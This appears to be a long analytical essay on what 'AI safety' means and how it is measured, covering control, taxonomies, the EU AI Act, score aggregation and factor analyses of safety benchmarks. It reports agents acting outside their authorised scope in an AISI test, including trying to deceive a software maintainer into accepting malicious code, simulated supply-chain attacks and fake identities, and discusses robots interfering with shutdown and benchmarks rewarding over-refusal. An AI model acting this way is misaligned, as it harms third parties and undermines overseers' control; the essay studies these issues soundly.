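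Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the 19 studies they reviewed scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. The verdict was weak even though they chose influential studies, which probably favours striking results. On the other hand, the studies covered models released up to mid-2025, and researchers cannot responsibly test the most dangerous behaviour under fully realistic conditions. The review also reports that unwanted behaviour can persist through safety training.

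### Staying within scope

Control also includes keeping a system within the limits people set for it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions outside the test's scope, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

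This evidence is stronger than the shutdown experiments in one respect, because the targets were real and nobody had prompted the agents to deceive anyone. But it also has considerable limits. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going out of scope, although agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. AISI does not know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. The runs were also not fully independent, since some agents reused material that an earlier agent had left behind.

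Being able to stop a system is of little use until someone knows it needs to be stopped. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so the activity was caught by general security monitoring.

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on.

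OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion from its own tests, and describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less favourable independent findings, which appear in the accompanying system card. In those independent evaluations, Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities.

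Both findings may be accurate. A claim that a model stays within scope, like a robustness claim, holds only under particular conditions, so a score of 0% in one setting may not carry over to another. The increase that AISI found is also hard to interpret, because if AISI counted completed attacks, part of the increase may come from Astra's greater skill rather than from more frequent attempts. But an agent that has become better at overcoming obstacles will cause more damage outside its scope even if it leaves that scope no more often.

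### Putting oversight first

Adaptive Agents' *Beyond Alignment* argues that if developers cannot be sure what a model has learned to pursue, they might do better to focus on catching its mistakes. The essay compares general-purpose AI to stem cells, which are hard to predict because they can turn into almost any kind of cell. According to the essay, nobody can set the right values in such a system in advance, partly because people disagree about values and partly because the system may reinterpret its goals in new situations. Societies never made people perfectly moral either, and rely instead on courts, elections, and checks and balances.

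The essay therefore recommends continuous monitoring, stress-testing, "circuit breakers" that shut a system down under certain conditions, and outcome-based regulation that holds designers and operators personally responsible for harm. It calls this a "robustness" approach, but uses the word for the resilience of society and its AI systems together, which is much broader than the stability of a model's score.

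Much of this is persuasive. The AISI incident did no known damage because a maintainer looked carefully at some code and a security team noticed unusual traffic. Neither safeguard depended on the model's values. Uuk and colleagues also say that a misaligned system might remain under control if the safety measures around it are strong enough, but they note that researchers disagree about whether this can work for highly capable systems.

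In the earlier calculation, interfering with shutdown benefited the robot only if the effort reduced its payoff by less than 2. The firm can therefore remove the incentive without changing the robot's objective by making interference harder, for example by keeping the shutdown mechanism on separate hardware that the robot cannot reach. But if the task is worth 100 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 20, and a more capable robot may find interference easier. Oversight that was adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for this one. AISI acknowledges this problem with its own decision to allow internet access, which it had judged acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit quickly enough.

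The essay's comparison with drug recalls and airbags also has a weak point, because a drug does nothing to prevent its own recall, whereas an AI system might resist being shut down. A circuit breaker works only if the system cannot interfere with it or has no reason to, and whether it has a reason depends on what it pursues. Regulation by outcomes also responds only after the harm, which is tolerable for a broken parcel but useless when the harm is irreversible. Oversight can do much to keep a system under control, but it depends more on the system's cooperation as the system becomes more capable.

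### When the controller intends harm

A counterfeiter who sends fake medicines by robot may have excellent control over it. The robot stops when he presses the button, changes its route when he tells it to, and reports any fault in the stop mechanism. It meets every requirement for corrigibility, but his customers may still die because they have no way to stop it and he doesn't want to.

Taking some control away from the user would make the robot safer. A developer could train it to refuse illegal deliveries, much as chatbots refuse to help with weapons. Uuk and colleagues note that, for this reason, a system aligned with its developer may be less controllable for its user. But this safeguard wouldn't help if the developer were the one selling the medicines.

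## Whether safety is one property or several

Any safety score for the counterfeiter's robot would depend on how much weight the scorer gave to the robot's obedience and to the danger to customers. People who call safety "multidimensional" because of such cases may mean that the word "safety" covers several properties, that these properties vary independently from one system to another, or that nobody should combine them into a single score.

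It takes separate arguments to show that robustness, controllability and alignment are different properties, that they vary independently, and that they shouldn't be combined into one number. A person's left and right legs have separate lengths, but someone with a long left leg nearly always has a long right one too. Similarly, we could expect careful developers to achieve all three properties together, even if the properties are different. The length and width of a field can vary independently, but a farmer buying seed needs to know only the area. We could likewise want one number for safety, even if the properties vary independently.

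### Where the lists put robustness

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by where in the process things went wrong, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. If its designers write down the wrong objective, the robot may knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster, or cover a mess with something it can't see through. If the right objective is impractical to check often, the robot has to guess which stray objects people would miss. Even with a correct objective, it may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while it is still learning, or use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Of these five problems, only the factory case is a robustness problem. The list leaves out deliberate attacks on the robot because it covers only accidents.

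*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) sorts safety problems into two categories. Each of its small simulated environments has a reward, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function, which scores what the designers want. An environment poses a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem if they match.

Ortega and Maini (2018) added a third category, assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates their scheme with a robotic vacuum cleaner. The machine might puncture its own bag to collect the same dirt again, which is a specification problem. It might break a vase because it has never encountered one, which is a robustness problem. Assurance covers whether people can understand the machine and switch it off.

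*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which means using machine learning against wider hazards such as cyberattacks. Robustness includes "competent errors", such as when a digital assistant that can book flights picks the wrong destination. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal can therefore count as a robustness problem, even though alignment is a separate category.

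*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) places robustness inside alignment. It treats robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE) as means to alignment, not ends in themselves. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) instead makes robustness the general heading and control one of its parts.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable", lists "safe" separately, and covers attacks under "secure and resilient".

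Several of the lists cover the problem of a system that people cannot switch off, but they put it under different categories.

| List | Place of robustness | Place of the stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | One of five accident problems | Mentioned under side effects |
| Leike and colleagues | One of two kinds of problem | Specification |
| Ortega and Maini | One of three kinds of problem | Assurance |
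| *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* | The heading for the whole list | Control, a part of robustness |
| Ji and colleagues | One of four principles of alignment | Controllability, a part of alignment |

Much of this disagreement is harmless because the lists classify different things. Amodei and colleagues classify causes of accidents, while Ji and colleagues classify properties that an aligned system should have. A robot that disables its stop button can fit a heading in each list, because its reward may never have mentioned the button and people have lost control of it.

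The lists contradict one another on whether a system with the wrong objective can be robust. By Leike and colleagues' test, an agent that reliably collects a faulty reward has a specification problem but no robustness problem. Ji and colleagues would not call that agent robust, because their definition of robustness includes the correctness of the objective. Two evaluators could therefore agree on everything the box-dropping robot does and still disagree about whether it is robust.

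The lists are good evidence that "safety" covers several properties, since they all separate problems with different causes or remedies. They do not establish how many, because the number depends on the list's purpose. They also provide no evidence that the properties vary independently, because they contain no measurements of actual systems.

### What European law leaves out of robustness

In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI included "technical robustness and safety" among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses the same phrase as its heading for Article 15 of the AI Act, although the Act's own title for the article is the more careful "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". Pairing robustness with safety could easily suggest that a robust system is more or less a safe one.

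According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in the article. These address risks including training data corrupted by an attacker and feedback loops in which a system's biased outputs reinforce its bias.

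Nearly all of this concerns how reliably a system does its job. Suppose a recruitment system predicts which applicants a firm's past managers would have hired. It could predict this accurately, even when CVs arrive in unusual formats, and resist hackers, while repeating the managers' prejudices. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions for checking such systems against the Act. Its questions about resilience include which software crashes, network outages and hardware faults the provider has tested for. A provider could answer all of these well even if its system predicts the wrong thing.

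Other parts of the Act fill some of this gap. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) explains that providers must also manage risks (Article 9), check their data and address possible bias (Article 10), ensure transparency (Article 13) and enable effective human oversight (Article 14). The stop button falls under Article 14, so the Act treats control separately from robustness. But none of these articles makes the correctness of the objective a separate requirement. Providers have to find a wrong objective through risk management or bias checks, and in most cases they may assess their own compliance.

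The Act also bans some uses outright. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, that prohibits AI systems from generating non-consensual intimate material. The image generator that undresses people in photographs would probably fall under this ban, however robust it was. The same regulation postpones the obligations for high-risk systems. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists the delay as 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

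### Alignment answers to several kinds of norm

Separating robustness, controllability and alignment may not be enough, because alignment can also be divided. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) imagines that philosophers discover the true moral theory, everyone accepts it, and developers build it into every AI agent. The Jones family sends one of these agents to do the weekly shopping, but it goes to build wells and hand out medical supplies instead and never returns, because the theory implies that helping people in desperate need matters more than buying the family's groceries.

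The agent in Baum's story is perfectly aligned with morality but badly violates the family's intentions. Baum concludes that even if everyone agreed completely about morality, AI systems would still face other legitimate demands, such as those of law, custom and the user's wishes. This goes further than the problem that people disagree about values, because nobody in his story disagrees.

He also separates what a system achieves from how it achieves it, and asks whose standards apply. Peter asks his assistant, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant. Adam gets the table by threatening the shift manager. Peter gets the result he wanted, but most people would not accept the method. If Peter approves of the threat, Adam is fully aligned with Peter but still violates society's standards.

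Anyone reporting an alignment score therefore has to state the standard used. Baum defines the degree of alignment as increasing with the proportion of a system's behaviour that meets a chosen standard. This makes the standard explicit but ignores how severe each failure is. An assistant that leaks a customer's card details once in a hundred bookings would score the same as one that is rude once in a hundred. Baum is also unsure that any system could be aligned "all things considered", since there may be no single action that meets every standard.

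Baum's treatment of safety is less convincing. He defines safety as a quantity that increases with a system's robustness against harmful malfunctions, leaving aside malicious interference. By this definition, an AI system that terrorists use to attack critical infrastructure can be perfectly safe if it works as they intend. Baum accepts this because he thinks requiring morally permissible goals would confuse safety with ethics. But we can count the people an attack would hurt without deciding whether the attackers' cause is just. Deciding how much risk is acceptable does involve moral judgement, but so does deciding how many malfunctions are "sufficiently few", which his own definition of sufficient safety requires.

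### How the word "safety" has widened

Baum's definition is narrow by current standards. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the word "safety" now covers far more than it used to. The term "concept creep" comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to expand in two directions. "Bullying" originally meant repeated, intentional aggression by more powerful children against weaker ones. It spread sideways to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and downwards to milder behaviour, including acts that were neither intentional nor repeated.

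Fearnley and Habli start from a common definition in safety science, which treats safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health mostly meant bodily injury and severe psychological damage. In discussions of AI, they argue, safety has expanded to other kinds of harm, including systemic injustice, such as biased hiring and the erosion of democracy, and the possible extinction of humanity. It has also expanded to less severe harms, such as the anxiety and isolation that chatbots or social media may cause. They attribute much of this expansion to the technology itself. A nuclear plant's control system could cause a terrible accident, but it couldn't hold an intimate conversation with a lonely teenager, as a chatbot can.

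The wider meaning of safety has benefits. Risk assessors who look only for injuries will miss other harms that AI systems cause, and may miss how different harms combine. Fearnley and Habli also expect the wider meaning to improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safety" could mean many things, developers have to state which harms they considered and for whom they made the risk acceptable.

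Defining safety broadly also has costs. After the UK's AI summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli add that researchers have fallen out over including both injustice and extinction. A vague term also makes it easier to present a general improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety.

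Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the change is good overall, but they ask people to be explicit about what they mean by safety. That would remove much of the confusion, because a dispute about whether unfair hiring is "really" a safety issue matters less once everyone calls it unfair hiring. However, adding harms to an average could still reduce the weight given to deaths without anyone deciding that deaths matter less. If an index gives equal weight to fatal accidents and two other kinds of harm, fatal accidents count for a third of the score. If people later add seventeen milder harms, still equally weighted, that share falls to a twentieth.

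### The case for a single number

Expected harm is a better candidate for combining harms than an equal-weight index, because it counts severe harms for more. It weights the severity of each possible harm by its probability and gives one number no matter how many kinds of harm are involved. A firm must also decide whether to release its robot, which seems to require a threshold on some scale.

Suppose the firm can choose between two robots that cost the same. Over a million deliveries, robot X would on average break 2,000 parcels and injure four people, while robot Y would break 12,000 parcels and injure two. If a broken parcel costs £50 and an injury counts as a loss of V, the expected harm is £100,000 + 4V for X and £600,000 + 2V for Y. Robot Y is better if V is more than £250,000.

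A firm that buys robot X to save parcels acts as if avoiding an injury were worth less than £250,000, whether or not anyone has done the calculation. People may find it offensive to put a price on an injury, but a defender of expected harm can fairly reply that pricing it shows the firm a trade-off it would otherwise make without noticing.

But the firm cannot use this calculation to decide what V should be. Customers who lose parcels and pedestrians who get hurt may choose very different values for it. And injuries are among the easier harms to price, because courts and insurers do it regularly. It is much less clear how many unfair job rejections are as bad as one broken leg, or what value to put on a small loss of trust in elections.

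An estimate of expected loss can be useless when the probability of failure is unknown, even if people agree on what a failure would cost. Suppose a failure would cost £1 billion, and experts put its annual probability somewhere between one in ten million and one in ten thousand. The expected loss is then between £100 and £100,000 a year. If the firm's threshold is £10,000 a year, that range is too wide to determine whether it should go ahead.

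A single number is also of little use in choosing a repair, because an engineer has to know what went wrong, and a robot that slips in the rain may have the same expected harm as one that delivers to lit porches. Remedies do sometimes overlap. Ji and colleagues list adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail, as mainly a method for robustness that also contributes to controllability.

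The argument from thresholds is weaker than it looks, because a yes-or-no decision can depend on several conditions. A learner who runs a red light fails the driving test, even with full marks on the theory paper. Similarly, under the AI Act, excellent accuracy (Article 15) does not excuse poor human oversight (Article 14).

The conditions for safety can also differ between uses. *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, a method for building safety arguments for autonomous systems, treats a lack of robustness as one concern among several. It lets developers argue that their system does not need adversarial robustness, but a team with expertise in safety, AI and the application must approve the argument.

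Separate conditions work well for ruling systems out, but they do not help the firm choose between two robots that both pass, or decide how strict each condition should be when a stricter limit on injuries would mean more broken parcels. Those decisions require weighing one kind of harm against another, which calculating expected harm does explicitly.

### Combining three scores

Evaluators rarely know the expected harm; they have only test scores. Suppose they score two systems from 0 to 1 on three properties.

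| | Robustness | Controllability | Alignment | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| System B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The mean favours A, and the minimum favours B. Taking the mean allows A's high robustness and controllability to compensate for its poor alignment. A's lead is also very fragile. If alignment has weight w and the other two properties share the remaining weight equally, A's score is

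0.925 × (1 − w) + 0.30 × w = 0.925 − 0.625w.

This is below B's 0.70 whenever w exceeds 0.36. Equal weights give alignment 0.33, so raising that weight slightly reverses the ranking.

Using the minimum makes sense when any one weakness is enough to cause disaster, but it ignores every score except the lowest. A system that scored 0.31 on all three properties would rank above A, even though it is barely better on alignment and far worse on the other two.

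The minimum also depends on how hard each test is. Suppose the evaluators replace their robustness test with a harder one, on which A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.25. A's lowest score is still 0.30, but B's is now 0.25, so A now has the higher minimum even though neither system has changed. To use the minimum, the evaluators must know that, for example, 0.30 on alignment is worse than 0.70 on robustness, and the test scores alone don't establish that.

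The mean and the minimum also never fall when robustness rises, and changing the weights or the tests cannot fix this. Making the box-dropping robot more robust can increase the firm's losses, yet either index would show an improvement or no change. Expected harm avoids this mistake because it is calculated from consequences, but the calculation requires knowing how large and how likely each harm would be, which evaluators often don't.

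Evaluators who have only the three scores should publish all three and set a minimum for each. If the minimum is 0.60, A fails and B passes. If it is 0.80, both fail, so B can beat A and still not be good enough to release.

### Causes and components

Whether a combined score is meaningful also depends on how it relates to the measurements behind it. In psychological testing, a "construct" is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers infer from measurements because they cannot observe it directly. They distinguish constructs that cause the measurements from constructs that consist of them.

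A fever raises the readings of a thermometer in the mouth and another in the ear. In symbols, if η is the construct and xᵢ is one of the measurements,

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ,

where λᵢ is how strongly the construct affects that measurement and εᵢ is an error. The two readings should agree closely because they have the same cause. If everything is on a standard scale, the errors are unrelated, and the λs are 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation between the measurements is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Throwing away one thermometer loses some precision but does not change what the other one measures.

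A household's wealth works differently. It consists of savings, property and other assets, so the arrow points the other way:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃,

where each γ is the weight of one component. People with valuable houses may have small savings, and this does not make wealth a bad concept. But leaving out the house changes what the total means.

Some safety tests probably measure the same underlying property. If fifty tests use slightly different wordings of the same jailbreak, a model's resistance to that kind of attack should affect all fifty results, and evaluators could drop one test with little loss. Overall safety is made up of several properties, as wealth is made up of different assets. Making a model easier to switch off is one of the things that make it safer, rather than a result of some underlying safety, so an index that leaves out controllability does not measure overall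 safety.

Whether safety is one property or several affects how to interpret correlations between safety test results. If safety has several components, they can correlate weakly and still together make up safety, but weak correlations are a reason to measure each one. Strong correlations would not show that the components are the same property. Robustness and controllability, for example, might rise together because the same rich companies spend money on both.

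One component may sometimes cause another. For example, the robot in the off-switch game is controllable partly because of its alignment. Developers could test for such a link by changing only how a model treats people's objections and checking whether it shuts down more readily. A correlation between alignment scores and shutdown scores across many models could not establish that link, because those models will also differ in many other ways.

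## What statistical studies of safety benchmarks show

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called "items", with a rule for scoring the responses. When researchers run many models on many benchmarks, they can calculate which scores rise and fall together. These correlations are good evidence about whether one number can summarise the scores, but weaker evidence about what the scores measure.

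### From test scores to hidden attributes

Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot scored 92% on a safety benchmark. The score has construct validity if it measures what the developer claims, in this case safety. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition from Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A bathroom scale is valid for weight because people have weight and heavier people push the needle further.

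When an attribute is less tangible than weight, researchers have to check indirectly whether a test measures it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts two such checks from the social sciences. Convergent validity requires tests of the same attribute to agree, and discriminant validity requires them to agree less with tests of other attributes. For example, two bathroom scales should rank a group of people in almost the same order, and neither ranking should match the results of an eye test as closely.

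Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could explain all the correlations among a set of tests. Suppose they test many chatbots on three invented benchmarks. "Weapons" and "Fraud" contain harmful requests, and a chatbot earns a point for each one it refuses. "Harmless" contains innocent requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill the yeast in a dough, and a chatbot earns a point for each one it answers.

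| Correlation | Weapons | Fraud | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 0.72 | −0.63 |
| Fraud | 0.72 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Harmless | −0.63 | −0.56 | 1 |

If a single factor causes all three scores, the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, which measure the factor's effect on each benchmark. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7 reproduce every correlation in the table, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × −0.7 = −0.63 and 0.8 × −0.7 = −0.56. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains, so the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average.

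One factor fits these results perfectly. A chatbot that scores high on it refuses almost everything, including the question about yeast, so calling the factor "safety" would be a mistake, and "reluctance to answer" would be a better name. Researchers have to choose the name because the calculation produces only the loadings.

Three benchmarks are also too few to test whether one factor is enough, because researchers can often find three loadings that match the three correlations exactly. With eight benchmarks, a single factor has only eight loadings to match 28 correlations, so it can fail to fit, and researchers can measure the mismatch.

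Item response theory starts from the individual items instead of the total scores. In its most common form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Take an item with a difficulty of 1. A model with an ability of 1 passes it half the time. If a is 2, a model with an ability of 2 passes 88% of the time and a model with an ability of 0 passes 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item reveals much less about which model is better. (On a safety benchmark, "ability" may be nothing more than a tendency to refuse.)

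If chatbots refuse 95% of blunt requests for harmful help but only 60% of disguised ones, the disguised requests may be harder, or they may measure a different tendency. If they are only harder, a single θ for each chatbot should predict its responses to both kinds. Researchers can test this by hiding some of the responses, fitting statistical models with one θ or several per chatbot, and checking which model better predicts the hidden responses.

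### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score may rise just because models are becoming more capable overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked for this in 26 chat models. They combined 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among the models. They then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

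| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a language model rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

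The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues treat as measures of alignment, therefore look much like capability tests. A company could train a larger model, report a better alignment score and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They contrast this with robustness research, where some methods have made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable.

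MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people or language models like an answer, and a model can earn a high score by being good at mathematics. Results on these benchmarks therefore don't establish that robustness is a distinct safety property while alignment is just competence. Ren and colleagues say that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. More capable models did worse on the sycophancy test, which is closer to the worry about wrong goals because a model that flatters its users may have learned to seek approval.

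These figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. A correlation between safety and capability scores also doesn't prove that a safety benchmark measures only capability, because the two scores may have a common cause.

### How many factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied whether safety benchmarks measure one thing. They collected 192 models' responses to eight benchmarks, with 5,255 items in total, and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. Their factor analysis covers the 134 models with a valid score on every item they kept.

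A single factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The single-factor model fitted badly. Its RMSEA, which measures the gap between the correlations a model predicts and those observed, was 0.32, while the conventional cutoff for a good fit is 0.06. A second measure of fit, the CFI, reached its conventional threshold of 0.95 only with three factors.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmark scores responses |
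|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | A language model judges them |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program looks for set phrases |

The clearest result resembles the invented example. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. If an average of such scores includes more tests of refusal than of helpfulness, a developer can therefore raise it by making a chatbot refuse more requests of every kind.

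Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that combined scores are easier to estimate from a few items when their components agree. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score raised the mean correlation among these three benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. But the reversed score rises when a model refuses harmless questions, so a combined score can be statistically coherent and still be a poor guide to what anyone wants from a chatbot.

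The number of factors is less certain. Parallel analysis keeps only factors that explain more than random data of the same size would. One version kept three factors, while a version based on principal components, which tends to keep too few, kept two. An analysis of the individual items also favoured two by one standard criterion. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion, which seems right. They also warn that their factor names only summarise which benchmarks group together. The warning is needed because Do-Not-Answer falls under "truthfulness" even though it consists of requests a model should refuse.

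Even one benchmark can combine several properties. Stewart and colleagues examined HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford University, for evidence of a single tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Four of its datasets looked suitable, but on three of them models passed more than 90% of the items on average, so those three could hardly distinguish between models. That left HarmBench, on which 81 models passed 67% of the items.

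One study compared using a single θ per model with using three, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Predictions were scored by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The version with three θs had a log-loss of 0.258, against 0.322 for the best version with a single θ. The copyright items differed most from the rest, probably because a model's response depends on which texts it memorised in training as well as on its willingness to refuse. Without those items, separating the other two kinds of request reduced log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278.

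When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a single HarmBench score, the two groups still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately on each kind of request, the groups differed on only one item. This fits the idea that the single score mixes different things, but matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences between the companies.

### Agreement among benchmarks with the same label

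If "refusal" or "bias" were a single measurable attribute, different benchmarks for it should rank models in a similar order. Desai and colleagues tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on answer format, then grouped the remaining 48 by the concept each was supposed to measure.

Scores on benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, were mostly correlated. Correlations were much weaker among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks and among benchmarks of "safety detection" (telling safe content from unsafe), and many were near or below zero. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

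Desai and colleagues do not take the weak correlations as evidence that the benchmarks are badly made, because a safety concept may have many dimensions and may depend on the user, the setting and the standard applied. For example, a benchmark of bias in hiring and a benchmark of bias in jokes could both be good.

Some benchmarks seem to measure the wrong thing. In a typical BBQ item, a woman and a man go to the gym together, and the model must choose an answer about which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the man may be biased, or it may reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks better than they matched rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that a BBQ score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model.

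The method of scoring also affects how closely benchmarks correlate. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. In a cruder comparison, which separated benchmarks only by whether a language model judged the answers, a shared concept did not help predict the correlation at all. Ren and colleagues show how much the scoring formula can matter with an example from calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration error had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96.

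The three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found may reflect scoring methods as much as kinds of safety. A language model judges the responses in all four "refusal strictness" benchmarks and in none of the others, and only the two "contextual harm" benchmarks look for set phrases. Their data cannot separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the kind of safety, because each benchmark appears with only one scoring method.

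The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is harder to attribute to scoring method, because HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard both use a language model as judge, yet models that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. Desai and colleagues found the same strong inverse relationship with different models and a broader set of benchmarks.

### Noise and small samples

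Random error weakens correlations. Call a test's reliability the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error. If r is the correlation between two attributes and the tests have reliabilities k₁ and k₂, the correlation between the scores is about

r × √(k₁ × k₂).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.8. Researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.4 if both tests had a reliability of 0.5, and 0.77 if both had a reliability of 0.96.

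Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked for noise in a study of AI agents that used four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks with several steps. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers 18 models on the other three benchmarks.

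The benchmarks ranked these models very differently. The correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm, with each pair compared on a slightly different set of models. In an analysis that also included two knowledge tests, the median correlation was 0.22, and parallel analysis retained no factors. Random variation in the items probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the three safety scores had reliabilities of at least 0.96, estimated by comparing halves of each test.

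A common factor could still exist even though Wang and colleagues found none among 18 models. When they had only seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they added more. In a quarter of random groups of seven from the final 18, the correlation had a magnitude of at least 0.5, whether positive or negative.

Some of the scores also have obvious faults. A program that labels every record in R-Judge "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the benchmark's main metric, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. On AgentHarm, a model gets credit for failing at a harmful task, whether it refused or was not capable enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score but also labelled 96% of the harmless records in R-Judge as unsafe, so part of its apparent safety may be incompetence.

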